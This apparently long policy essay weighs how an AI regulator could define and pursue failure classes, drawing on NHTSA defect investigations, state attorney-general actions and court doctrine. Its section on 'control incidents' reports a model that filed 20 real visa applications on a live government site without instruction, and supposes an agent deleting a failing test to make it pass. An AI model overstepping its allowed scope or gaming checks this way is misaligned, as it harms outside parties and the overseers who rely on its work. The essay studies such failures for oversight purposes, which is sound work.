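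The engineers had full access to the design and the source code. They examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested parts on simulators and on six cars that NHTSA had bought from people who had complained. They identified two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle without leaving a fault code: two very precise failures in the pedal sensors, or a software malfunction that the backup system missed. In one pedal they found a tin whisker, a tiny filament of metal, that had caused the first of the two sensor failures. But the warranty records did not show the pattern of fault codes that such failures should have left, and they found no path through the software that would open the throttle by itself.

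NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The Transportation Secretary's announcement was much more definite: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The research firm Safety Research & Strategies (2011) objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

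The symptom was also hard to study. A typical event left no fault code or physical evidence and did not recur, and NASA never found a Toyota that would reproduce a large throttle opening by itself. The National Academies' *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Vehicle Safety Programs* adds that standard crash databases don't adequately represent such rare events. Some drivers had probably pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake, but NASA could not estimate how many. So after ten months of work, nobody could say what share of the reports each cause explained.

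One remedy, the brake override, could nevertheless deal with several causes. It closes the throttle when the driver presses the brake, and NASA considered it a broad defence against electronic, software and mechanical failures. NHTSA said it would consider requiring brake overrides in all passenger vehicles. An override would not help drivers who pressed the wrong pedal, since they would never touch the brake, but it could work even if the dispute about electronics was never settled.

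NHTSA also brought penalty cases that did not depend on that dispute. A carmaker must notify the agency within five business days of determining that a safety defect exists. In April 2010 Toyota paid the maximum penalty of $16.375 million for taking more than four months to report the sticking pedals. In December it agreed to pay the same amount after an investigation into whether its recall for trapped pedals was timely. A penalty for late notice doesn't fix the defect, but NHTSA only had to establish what Toyota knew and when, which is much easier than explaining every runaway car.

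### Defining a control incident

Recent US federal guidance defines one class of AI failure largely by its cause. NIST, NSA and CISA describe a control incident as significant, uninstructed action by one or more AI agents that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the agent's task or preserve human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

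Hoefer applies this definition to the Anthropic model that filed visa applications. Testers had asked the model to complete a practice form. When the form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications there. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the live site. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. The episode still looks much like a control incident, because the definition does not require harm to an outsider.

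Suppose instead that an attacker had hidden text on a web page telling the model to file the forms, a technique called prompt injection. The State Department would have received the same 20 applications, but under the guidance the action would count as instructed, and the attack would not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is useful because the repairs differ. A developer might respond to the attack by making the model ignore hostile text, but respond to the uninstructed action by restricting which websites the model can reach.

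An agency that counted only control incidents would overlook a product that attackers can easily steer, so it would need a separate class for those failures. In May, two NIST staff members had suggested a similar division in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). They separated attacks on AI systems from misuse and malfunction, but their working definition of the second category required harm. Dropping that requirement, as the October guidance does for control incidents, lets an agency count breakouts that caused no damage. The agency may still need to show harm, or likely harm, before using its legal powers.

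The words "significant" and "implicit" are the parts of the definition most open to dispute. If an operator asks an agent to make a failing software test pass and the agent deletes the test, one investigator might see a breach of an obvious unwritten rule, while another might just see bad work. Under the guidance, developers should set their own criteria and severity scores. The guidance leaves common scores to future work and is unclear about how to treat a request from an ordinary user who is neither the operator nor an adversary. But most of the dispute would concern facts that investigators can establish from good logs, such as what instructions the agent received and which systems it entered.

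### Would two investigators sort the same transcripts alike?

In their December 2025 letter, state attorneys general used a looser label, "sycophantic and delusional outputs". It describes a symptom, namely what the chatbot wrote. A broad label may work well in a warning, because companies can't avoid it by arguing over a definition. But it is harder to use for counting failures, because "delusional" could describe an answer that is itself detached from reality or one that encourages a user's delusion.

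In the hypothetical test below, two investigators work only from the label. Investigator A counts anything flattering or untrue, while Investigator B counts only replies that support a user's delusion.

| Invented transcript | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot agrees that a man's neighbours are poisoning him and suggests how to catch them | Yes | Yes |
| The chatbot says the man's fear sounds exhausting and asks whether he has seen a doctor | No | No |
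| The chatbot calls a clumsy poem a masterpiece | Yes | No |
| The chatbot invents a court ruling | Yes | No |
| The chatbot tells a lonely user that it is conscious and in love | Yes | No |
| At a novelist's request, the chatbot writes a scene about neighbours who poison a man | No | No |

They agree on only three of the six, although both have applied the label sensibly. A written rule would help. For example, the agency could count a conversation if the user sincerely states a belief about persecution or a special mission, nothing else in the conversation supports it, and the chatbot either says it is true or helps the user act on it. Only the first transcript meets that rule. Some cases would remain hard. A user who claims to be being poisoned by a neighbour is occasionally right, and a chatbot may resist a delusion for an hour before giving in. The agency could decide in advance to count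 a conversation where the chatbot eventually gives in once, whatever it said earlier.

It should then test the rule on a larger sample. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two investigators, A and B, apply the loose label to 200 transcripts. Both apply it to 30, A alone to 50, B alone to 10, and neither to the other 110. They agree on 140 of the 200, or 70%. A labels 40% of the transcripts and B labels 20%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 56% (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8). Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.56)/0.44, or about 0.32, which is poor.

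Suppose that under the written rule they both count 36, A alone counts six, B alone counts four, and neither counts the other 154. Agreement rises to 95%, and kappa to about 0.85. Researchers often treat a kappa above 0.8 as very good.

Under the loose label, A counts 80 failures and B counts 40. If A measured the baseline and B checked the repair, the number of failures would appear to have halved even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

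### Too narrow or too wide

Even a class that investigators can apply consistently may be the wrong size. Toyota's 2007 recall was too narrow because it covered only particular mats in particular cars, and the car in Santee had a mat from another model. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it defined its class as one model version affirming a user's belief that his neighbours are poisoning him. The developer could release a new version, or train the model to reject stories about poison, and the chatbot might still tell another user that God had chosen her to end a war.

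If the class of failures is too wide, no single remedy fits. Checking citations against a legal database would catch invented court rulings but do nothing about excessive praise or affirmed delusions. A broad class also lets a developer report progress by fixing the easiest part. If invented rulings made up 80 of every 100 failures and affirmed delusions made up five, a developer could eliminate the invented rulings and announce an 80% reduction in failures without reducing affirmed delusions.

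Before it opens a case, an agency can check whether it has defined the class too narrowly or too broadly. It can change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the language, the model version or the subject of the delusion, and see whether the failure still falls within the class. If it doesn't, the class is probably too narrow. The agency can also ask engineers to name one change that would prevent most of the failures. If they can't, the agency should consider splitting the class.

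A wide class can still be workable if one remedy works whatever the cause, as the brake override does. For affirmed delusions, the remedy might be a separate safeguard that checks replies before the user sees them, whether the model agreed because of its training or because of the conversation's length. The safeguard would make mistakes of its own, so the agency would have to test it too.

### Criteria for the first case

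An agency with several well-defined classes still has to choose between them. NHTSA's experience suggests that listing criteria is easier than agreeing how to use them. NHTSA considered the rate of complaints, the severity of the problem, and whether anyone had identified a defective component or root cause. The manager in charge of screening wanted all three before proposing an investigation. The director of the defects office did not think a root cause was necessary. NHTSA's lawyers believed they could force a recall by proving severity and either frequency or root cause.

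For a first AI case, six criteria seem most useful:

- **Frequency.** How often does the failure happen for a given amount of use?
- **Severity.** How bad is the harm when it happens, and can anyone reverse it?
- **Ease of reproduction.** Can a tester make the failure happen again? NASA's trouble with the Toyotas shows how much an investigation loses when nobody can.
- **Attribution.** Did the product cause the failure, or did the user, an attacker or another business? In the GM case the panel put too much of the explanation on the drivers.
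- **Legal duty.** Is there an existing obligation that the company has probably broken?
- **Remedy.** Is there a change that the company could make and the agency could check?

The last four criteria favour cases the agency can win, which is sensible for a first case but also risky. About 70% of the investigations NHTSA opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, and one of its managers told the auditors that too many investigations without a recall could damage its credibility with manufacturers. In 2013 the agency declined to investigate headlamp failures that had drawn about 400 complaints, partly because it doubted a recall would follow. Some screeners stopped proposing problems similar to those managers had rejected.

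The table below scores three candidates from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). The scores are invented for illustration.

| Candidate class | Frequency | Severity | Reproduction | Attribution | Legal duty | Remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed delusions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Invented legal citations | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| Agents that enter outside systems uninstructed | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

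Affirmed delusions get a low score for attribution because a user may have been ill before the first conversation. Invented citations are common and easy to reproduce, but the usual result is embarrassment or a fine for a lawyer who should have checked them. The agents get the highest score for severity because, although most known episodes have done little damage, the same behaviour could do great damage in a hospital or a power company.

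Invented citations win if every criterion has equal weight, but changing the weights produces a different winner:

| Weighting | Affirmed delusions | Invented citations | Uninstructed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 20 | **21** | 19 |
| Frequency and severity count double | **28** | 27 | 26 |
| Severity counts triple | 28 | 23 | **29** |
| Reproduction, attribution and legal duty count double | 29 | **32** | 28 |

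Each of these weightings is defensible. An agency worried about losing its first case might choose the last one, and an agency worried about catastrophe might triple the weight on severity. Someone who already favours a candidate could find defensible weights to support it, so the agency should fix and publish the weights before anyone scores the candidates.

Better evidence can also change the result. If tests showed that one chatbot affirmed the same scripted delusions much more often than its rivals, the agency could no longer attribute the difference to the users' illness. Raising the attribution score from 2 to 4 would bring the total for affirmed delusions to 22 and rank them first under equal weights. Such a test might take a few weeks, and the agency would probably learn more from it than from further discussion of the weights.

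Adding up scores can also let a high score on one criterion hide a fatal problem with another. A common, reproducible failure that breaks no law may be a good research subject, but the agency can't bring a case over it. Minimum scores would prevent this. If a 3 counts as a pass and attribution stands in for root cause, the rule that NHTSA's lawyers described would exclude invented citations, which fail on severity, and keep the other two candidates. Requiring a pass on legal duty as well would exclude the agents and leave only affirmed delusions. But that result depends on a single 3 for legal duty. If the agency's lawyers lowered it to a 2, no candidate would qualify, and the agency would have to define another class or find another legal duty before opening a case.

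The GM proposal, as NHTSA had framed it, would have failed under any scoring system. The air bag investigator had compared complaint rates and found nothing unusual, so the proposal would have scored badly on frequency. A class for cars that switched off while moving might have scored better, but nobody at NHTSA had proposed one.

The agency also needs to keep track of the candidates it rejects. After declining the GM proposal, NHTSA's panel asked for someone to monitor the air bags, and the screener who had written the proposal took on the task. The screener left in 2008, and the responsible manager never reassigned the task.

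## Whether narrow cases keep enforcement politically neutral

Supporters of narrow cases expect them to leave officials less room to favour friends or punish enemies. Suppose an agency announces that it will investigate any chatbot that affirms a scripted delusion in more than 6% of test conversations, and then tests every major product. A company that scores 8% can't easily claim that the agency picked it for its politics, and an official who wants to spare a friendly company with the same score has to explain why the published rule doesn't apply. Outsiders can check much less when an official finds that a developer is "too dangerous". The official could make that finding about one company, but not about another with similar models, without contradicting any published number.

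But someone has to choose which failure to enforce against, and the argument works only if they choose it before they know which companies will fail. The table gives invented results for three companies.

| Failures per 100 test conversations | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed delusions | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Invented legal citations | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 3 | 2 | 7 |

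An official who wants to pursue Company B can open a case on invented citations. The failure is real, the agency has counted it, and every company took the same test. The official could pursue Company C over medical advice. The choice of threshold also affects which companies are caught, since a limit of 6 for affirmed delusions catches only Company A, and lowering it to 4 adds Company B.

An official with enough failure classes to choose from can find a case against almost any company. If three companies are equally safe and their scores differ only randomly, each has a one-in-three chance of coming last on any given class. Over ten unrelated classes, the chance that a particular company comes last at least once is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%.

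A narrow case still limits a hostile official somewhat, because the failure has to exist and the company can usually end the case by fixing it. A company accused of being dangerous in general may never learn what would satisfy the official.

### A narrow case about the president

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, a Republican, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over their chatbots' responses to a prompt asking them to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Donald Trump last. The statement also called the answer from Microsoft's Copilot misleading, but did not say that Copilot had ranked Trump last.

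The demand had most of the features that are supposed to make a narrow case neutral. It concerned one prompt and answers anyone could count, went to several companies, and relied on an ordinary consumer protection statute. Bailey asked whether the companies had trained their chatbots to treat political viewpoints differently, and demanded all their internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs.

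A reasonable argument for such an inquiry is that a company may be deceiving its customers if it advertises a chatbot as neutral while training it to favour one side, whichever side benefits. Bailey also complained of wrong answers about the country's founding, including dates, which can be checked for accuracy.

A ranking of presidents is different because deciding which facts count for more is a political judgement. Bailey said the answers contradicted "objective historical facts" and pointed to Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and to the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states. The chatbots had cited other facts, some involving the word "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, according to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*. The libertarian magazine Reason accused Bailey of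 harassing companies for failing to spread pro-Trump propaganda. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* called the complaint in Bailey's letters the logical opposite of one from Jim Jordan, a House Republican who issued subpoenas to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed 16 technology companies to censor their AI products. Bailey was in effect objecting that the companies had censored too little.

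One way to test whether a demand like Bailey's is neutral is to ask whether the same office would have written to four companies if their chatbots had ranked Joe Biden last. Bailey described the letters as a response to censorship "targeted at our President", which suggests it would not have. A fairer inquiry might have asked each chatbot matched questions about politicians of both parties and counted the differences in treatment, although people would still argue over which questions matched.

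### Who signed and who sued

The following month, Missouri joined a much less partisan effort. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots' sexual and manipulative conversations with children. Internal documents had shown that Meta allowed its assistants to flirt with children as young as eight, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL LEADS 44 STATES IN DEMANDING COMPANIES END PREDATORY AI* (2025). Two Republicans and two Democrats led the group. The National Association of Attorneys General's list of signatories includes 42 states, 24 with Republican attorneys general at the time and 18 with Democratic ones, plus American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The eight states that didn't sign were evenly split between the parties.

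Forty-two attorneys general signed the December letter on "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, which went to 13 companies. Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, described them as a bipartisan group from 42 states and territories, while MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* counted 41 states and the District of Columbia. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, a Republican, helped lead the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter to A.I* (2025).

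Once states began to sue, the party balance changed:

| Action | Companies | Attorneys general | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, August 2025 | 12 or 13, depending on the list | 44 | 24 Republican, 18 Democratic, 2 from territories |
| Letter, December 2025 | 13 | 42 | Both parties |
| Investigation, June 2026 | OpenAI | 42 | Both parties |
| Florida lawsuit, June 2026 | OpenAI | 1 | Republican |
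| Eight lawsuits, October 2026 | OpenAI | 8 | 7 Republican, 1 Democratic |
| Texas lawsuit, 2026 | OpenAI | 1 | Republican |
| California and Oregon lawsuits, November 2026 | OpenAI | 2 | Democratic |

At least twelve states had sued OpenAI by mid-November, nine with Republican attorneys general and three with Democratic ones. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) found that the October suits had "a notable partisan cast". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) called the same suits a bipartisan effort, which is true only because Arizona took part. The suits also don't represent eight independent judgements, because the states coordinated them and shared counsel, and the complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

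The numbers don't show that party loyalty drove the suits. Signing a letter takes little effort, and the August letter proposed no specific enforcement, while a lawsuit takes years and a lot of staff. Many Democratic attorneys general may have preferred to wait for the 42-member investigation, which New York's Democratic attorney general was leading. The October suits came less than three weeks before the midterm elections, but California and Oregon sued about two weeks after the elections. Kansas, Montana, Oregon and Texas all sued without having signed the August letter, so whether attorneys general signed it did not reliably predict whether they would sue.

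The June investigation is harder to reconcile with the neutrality argument because it was the broadest of these actions. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that it covered user safety, data practices and child protection. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that the subpoena also asked about advertising, deep learning models and sycophancy. Neither party holds close to 42 attorney general's offices, so both must have supported the investigation, while the more specific October suits split seven to one by party. California's suit, which challenges how OpenAI develops and tests its models, came from a Democrat. Oregon's came from another Democrat but resembled the Republican suits in accusing OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe for children. There is evidently no simple relationship between how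 broad a case is and which party brings it.

OpenAI objects that the states singled it out. After the October suits, its spokesperson said that policy should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states can reply that ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, so a case against OpenAI protects the most people. They can also point to Meta, which in August agreed to an $18 billion child safety settlement with nearly every state and then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

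Market share doesn't show that ChatGPT fails more often than its rivals. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that incidents across the country, rather than a specific one in Oregon, prompted the state's suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Comparing several chatbots on the same test would answer OpenAI's objection better than suits from any number of states.

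### What courts will review

A company that suspects favouritism or revenge can go to court, but American judges review a decision to act much more readily than a decision to do nothing. The leading case on inaction is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, arguing that nobody had shown the drugs to be safe and effective for that purpose. The agency refused. It doubted it had jurisdiction and said it would not have intervened anyway without a serious danger to public health.

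The Court sided with the agency and held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. It reasoned that an agency must weigh whether someone broke the law, whether it would win, and whether its staff's time would be better spent elsewhere, and that judges are poorly suited to review those decisions. It also reasoned that an agency that does nothing isn't using its coercive power against anyone. Congress can overcome the presumption by writing a statute that tells the agency when to act. The Court left open whether judges could review a refusal that violated the Constitution, or a policy so extreme that it amounted to the agency abandoning its duties. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought courts should review refusals deferentially instead of presuming that they cannot review them.

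*Heckler* gives agencies broad discretion not to enforce, and an AI agency with a few dozen staff needs it to leave most complaints alone. But it would also protect an official who quietly dropped a case against a political ally, which makes it harder for the agency to look neutral. *Heckler* concerns federal agencies, but state courts usually give prosecutors similar discretion.

A company that an agency does pursue has better, though still difficult, options. It can claim selective enforcement, but courts generally require evidence that the agency spared others in a similar position for an improper reason. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required such evidence before defendants could obtain the prosecutors' files. An AI developer would have to show that its rivals' chatbots failed about as often, and it probably has no access to their logs.

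A company facing enforcement can also claim that the government is retaliating against it for speech that the First Amendment protects. It has to show that the speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech caused the action. The government can often win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the speech. A well-documented failure therefore protects an agency that is falsely accused of retaliation, but it may also give an agency that is retaliating a plausible excuse.

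The FTC's demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, shows how these claims work at the investigation stage. In 2023 the group reported that major brands' advertisements had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X, and several advertisers left the platform. In May 2025 the FTC demanded its records, including communications with advertisers and other groups. The FTC's lawyers said they were investigating whether advertisers and their advisers had illegally coordinated boycotts, and the agency had sent demands to other organisations too. The lawyers argued that Media Matters should wait to challenge the demand until the FTC asked a court to enforce it.

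Media Matters sued instead, and in August 2025 federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked the demand because the group was likely to prove retaliation. She relied partly on the demand's breadth and partly on earlier remarks by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and several aides. Before becoming chair, Ferguson had called for the agency to investigate progressives and others fighting disinformation. That October an appeals court declined to suspend the ruling while the FTC appealed.

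The judge blocked the demand even though the suspected offence was fairly specific. Officials' earlier remarks about the target mattered more. Such remarks could matter again in any challenge to the FTC's 2026 AI inquiry, which extends to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Missouri has a similar history. In 2024 another federal judge blocked a demand that Bailey's office had sent to Media Matters over the same reporting.

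The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a broad judgement about a company. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) recounts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two rulings that are hard to reconcile. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law.

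A military buyer has good reason to worry about a supplier that can influence how its product behaves, and the appeals majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But any developer that updates its own models has some influence over them. If the government designates only the developer that publicly argued with it, that dispute is an obvious alternative explanation for the designation. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

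A narrow case might have given the judges specific claims to test. If the Pentagon had alleged that Claude stopped working during authorised operations, for instance, the judges could have asked how often this happened and whether other suppliers' models did the same. The different outcomes don't prove that the breadth of the allegations was the problem, because the two designations rested on different laws and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

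### Has anyone measured bias?

Vehicle regulation should be a good place to test the neutrality argument, because NHTSA has opened hundreds of specific defect investigations under presidents of both parties. But no well-known study establishes whether the agency is more lenient with politically connected carmakers, or whether narrow investigations are less partisan than broad ones.

Damavandi and Astvansh, in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, explain part of the gap. Researchers have concentrated on manufacturers and on investigations that ended in a recall, and have paid little attention to how a regulator decides to open or close a case. To make such research possible, they collected data by hand on 628 investigations that NHTSA opened and 577 that it closed between January 2009 and May 2021, involving 187 manufacturers. They linked the investigations to complaints, reports of deaths and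 injuries, and companies' financial records. The data include investigations that produced no recall, so researchers can see cases that NHTSA dropped.

A researcher could test for bias by checking whether NHTSA was more likely to investigate some manufacturers than others with similar complaint rates and injuries. General Motors would be an interesting case because the US government owned about 61% of the company after its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. During that period, NHTSA was pursuing Toyota, a foreign competitor. If NHTSA opened fewer GM investigations per serious complaint while the government was a shareholder, that would be some evidence of favour. The ignition-switch case alone isn't evidence of this, because NHTSA first declined to investigate it in 2007, before the government owned any of GM.

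Even with good data, such a test might miss a modest bias. The 628 investigations come to about three per manufacturer, and the number of complaints depends on publicity. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) found in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* that US newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. An AI agency that counts incidents from news reports could reproduce this press bias even if no official intended to favour anyone.

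NHTSA also has incentives unrelated to party. Damavandi and Astvansh write that a regulator looks better if it opens more investigations, while a NHTSA manager worried about opening too many that ended without a recall. Both pressures would favour easy cases, which may happen to involve smaller companies with fewer lawyers.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to publish the threshold for opening a case before anyone runs the test. NHTSA has a similar threshold for individual complaints. According to Damavandi and Astvansh, staff rate each complaint's severity from 1 to 5, based on how easily a driver could detect the fault and how much harm it could do. A 5 is grounds for a preliminary evaluation, while staff gather more information on the rest. An AI agency could set a threshold for failure rates and treat any later change to it as a new rule that applies only to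 future tests.

A published threshold makes it harder for officials to adjust the standard to spare a friendly company, but they still decide which failures get a threshold. Missouri, for example, could have published one for presidential rankings. Officials must also judge severity, and two who agree on the scale may still disagree about whether a conversation that left a user frightened for a week caused moderate or major harm.

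Running the same test on every comparable product would address most of OpenAI's complaint. It would also help courts, because if a company were the only one under investigation despite having the same failure rate as its rivals, the results would give it some of the evidence needed for a selective enforcement claim. The agency should use the same prompts, settings and number of conversations for each product, and publish all the results, including those of companies it doesn't pursue.

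An official could still write the test around one product's known weakness, or define "comparable" to leave out a favoured company. An agency could reduce the first risk by having outsiders write some of the prompts and keeping those secret until testing begins. If five companies fail and the agency can afford only one case, it needs a published rule for choosing, such as ranking cases by the estimated number of users affected. That rule would usually put the market leader first, so OpenAI might still face the first case, but it could check whether the agency had followed the rule.

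The agency should also write down why it declines a case, which NHTSA's panel failed to do with the GM proposal. A short note giving the failure rate, the legal obstacle and the name of the person who decided would take perhaps an hour. If publishing the note would damage a company that had done nothing wrong, the agency could keep it confidential for a year or two.

Written reasons can't force an agency to open a case, and an official acting in bad faith will write "limited resources", which is always true. The reasons also wouldn't necessarily get a challenger into court, because the Supreme Court said in 1987 that explaining a decision doesn't make it reviewable if judges couldn't otherwise review it. Auditors and legislators could still read several years of these reasons together and check whether companies close to the government kept getting the benefit of the doubt, although the officials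 who wrote them might have left by then.

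## How a defect investigation runs, from car parts to driving software

Once an agency has chosen a failure class, it has to build a case from the reports. NHTSA has published its procedure for this, and auditors have checked how well the agency follows it. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation does the work. It had just over 90 employees in 2020, a few dozen more than the EU's AI enforcement unit had in mid-2026.

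### From complaint to recall

The office screens complaints before it opens an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the office received 75,267 complaints in 2019, found that 32,482 needed a substantive review, and opened 37 new investigations. It also oversaw 966 recalls that year. NHTSA says that carmakers often agree to a recall after informal discussions, so it doesn't need to investigate. But the law firm Honigman writes in *Part I Navigating NHTSA* that manufacturers start the vast majority of recalls with little or no involvement from NHTSA.

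To decide which problems to investigate, staff rate each one's severity from 1 to 5 and plot it on a grid against how often the fault occurs, adjusted for the number of vehicles. Each position on the grid is green, yellow or red. On the generic version, a fault that gives no warning and could kill someone is yellow at the lowest of five frequency levels and red at the other four. A fault that could cause only minor injuries is never red. If an AI agency copied the grid, affirmed delusions would probably count as hard to detect.

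NHTSA sets no minimum number of reports for opening an investigation, according to its booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*. If it decides to investigate, it opens a *preliminary evaluation* by publishing a short summary and sending the manufacturer a letter demanding its records of complaints, crashes, injuries, warranty claims and design changes. The manufacturer can also argue that there is no defect. Investigators then close the case, accept a recall or move to an *engineering analysis*, in which they can test vehicles, survey owners and demand data from competitors.

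If investigators find a defect and the manufacturer still won't act, a panel of experts from across the agency reviews the evidence, and NHTSA can send a recall request letter. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA publishes an initial decision so that the manufacturer and the public can respond, and it can then issue a final decision ordering a recall. The manufacturer can challenge that order in federal court, where NHTSA has to prove its case.

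Few cases get that far, and those that do can take years. NHTSA began investigating air bag inflators made by ARC Automotive in July 2015 and asked for a recall in April 2023. ARC refused, and that September NHTSA made an initial decision that about 52 million inflators were defective. A year later it still hadn't made a final decision.

After a recall, NHTSA can open a *recall query* if it suspects that the repair doesn't work or that the recall left out some affected vehicles. The query can lead to a different repair or a wider recall.

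The table compares NHTSA's time targets with its actual averages. The averages come from *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general based mainly on 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019.

| Step | Main evidence | Possible results | Target | Average time open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Complaints, manufacturers' quarterly data, news reports | No action, informal talks or an investigation | None given | Not measured |
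| Preliminary evaluation | The manufacturer's records and arguments | Closure, recall or engineering analysis | 120 days | 617 days |
| Engineering analysis | Tests, inspections, surveys, competitors' data | Closure, recall or recall request | 365 days | 1,001 days |
| Recall request and decisions | The full file, the panel's review, responses from the company and the public | Recall, closure or a court case | None given | Not measured |
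| Recall query | Failures after the repair, tests of repaired vehicles | Closure, new repair or wider recall | 120 days | 488 days |

### Missed deadlines and missing files

Of the 27 investigations, 26 missed their targets. The true averages are longer than those in the table, because 11 of the cases were still open when the auditors measured them. NHTSA's booklet says that investigations generally end within 12 months. A smaller sample from 2021 looked better, with preliminary evaluations open for 296 days on average, but seven of its eight cases missed their targets and half were unfinished.

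Staff blamed the delays on heavy correspondence, slow internal approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time. Managers also wanted time to explain tactfully why they had rejected a petition from the public. Hiring did not increase the number of investigations. The teams that the auditors examined grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, while the number of new preliminary evaluations stayed at 17 or 18 a year. NHTSA would reply that it now gets more recalls by talking to manufacturers early, so counting investigations understates its work.

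If so, NHTSA needed good records of those talks, and it often didn't have them. In one case it decided not to investigate because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later the company had done nothing and could not recall the discussion. Documents were missing from 22 of the 24 files that the auditors could check for 2018 and 2019, and 74 of 182 problems under review had no priority score.

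The auditors also followed the ten problems with the highest priority scores, two from each investigative team. More than eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of them, including three it had scored red on its grid. The ten had been under review for 771 days on average. NHTSA's procedure did not require an investigation even for a red score, so managers could leave a serious problem in screening indefinitely without breaking a rule.

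Sophie Shulman, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, answered that missing an internal deadline did not make the agency's interventions inadequate. "We do not wait until an investigation is closed to hold a manufacturer accountable," she said, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). Her point is fair, since a recall can come well before an investigation closes, but it doesn't address the red problems that had no investigation.

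NHTSA accepted 10 of the audit's 12 recommendations and part of another. It declined to adopt one consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers but agreed to record the outcomes. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 22 audits issued between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them about NHTSA, so none checked its progress.

### Treating software as a car part

NHTSA can investigate a defect even if no technical standard covers the product. In a September 2016 enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) applied that power to automated driving. It said that software, including later updates, counts as motor vehicle equipment, so a dangerous software fault can lead to a recall just as a faulty carburettor can.

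The bulletin described two ways to establish a defect, both based on earlier court rulings. If nobody knows the cause, NHTSA can show a significant number of failures in normal use. If engineers know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA considers it a defect even before anything has gone wrong on the road. The second way is closer to acting on a capability concern, but NHTSA still has to identify a particular fault.

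The bulletin also covered drivers who stop paying attention, an issue that later arose with Tesla's cars. Under the bulletin, a system that lets the driver hand over control may pose an unreasonable risk if it doesn't account for a distracted driver suddenly having to take it back.

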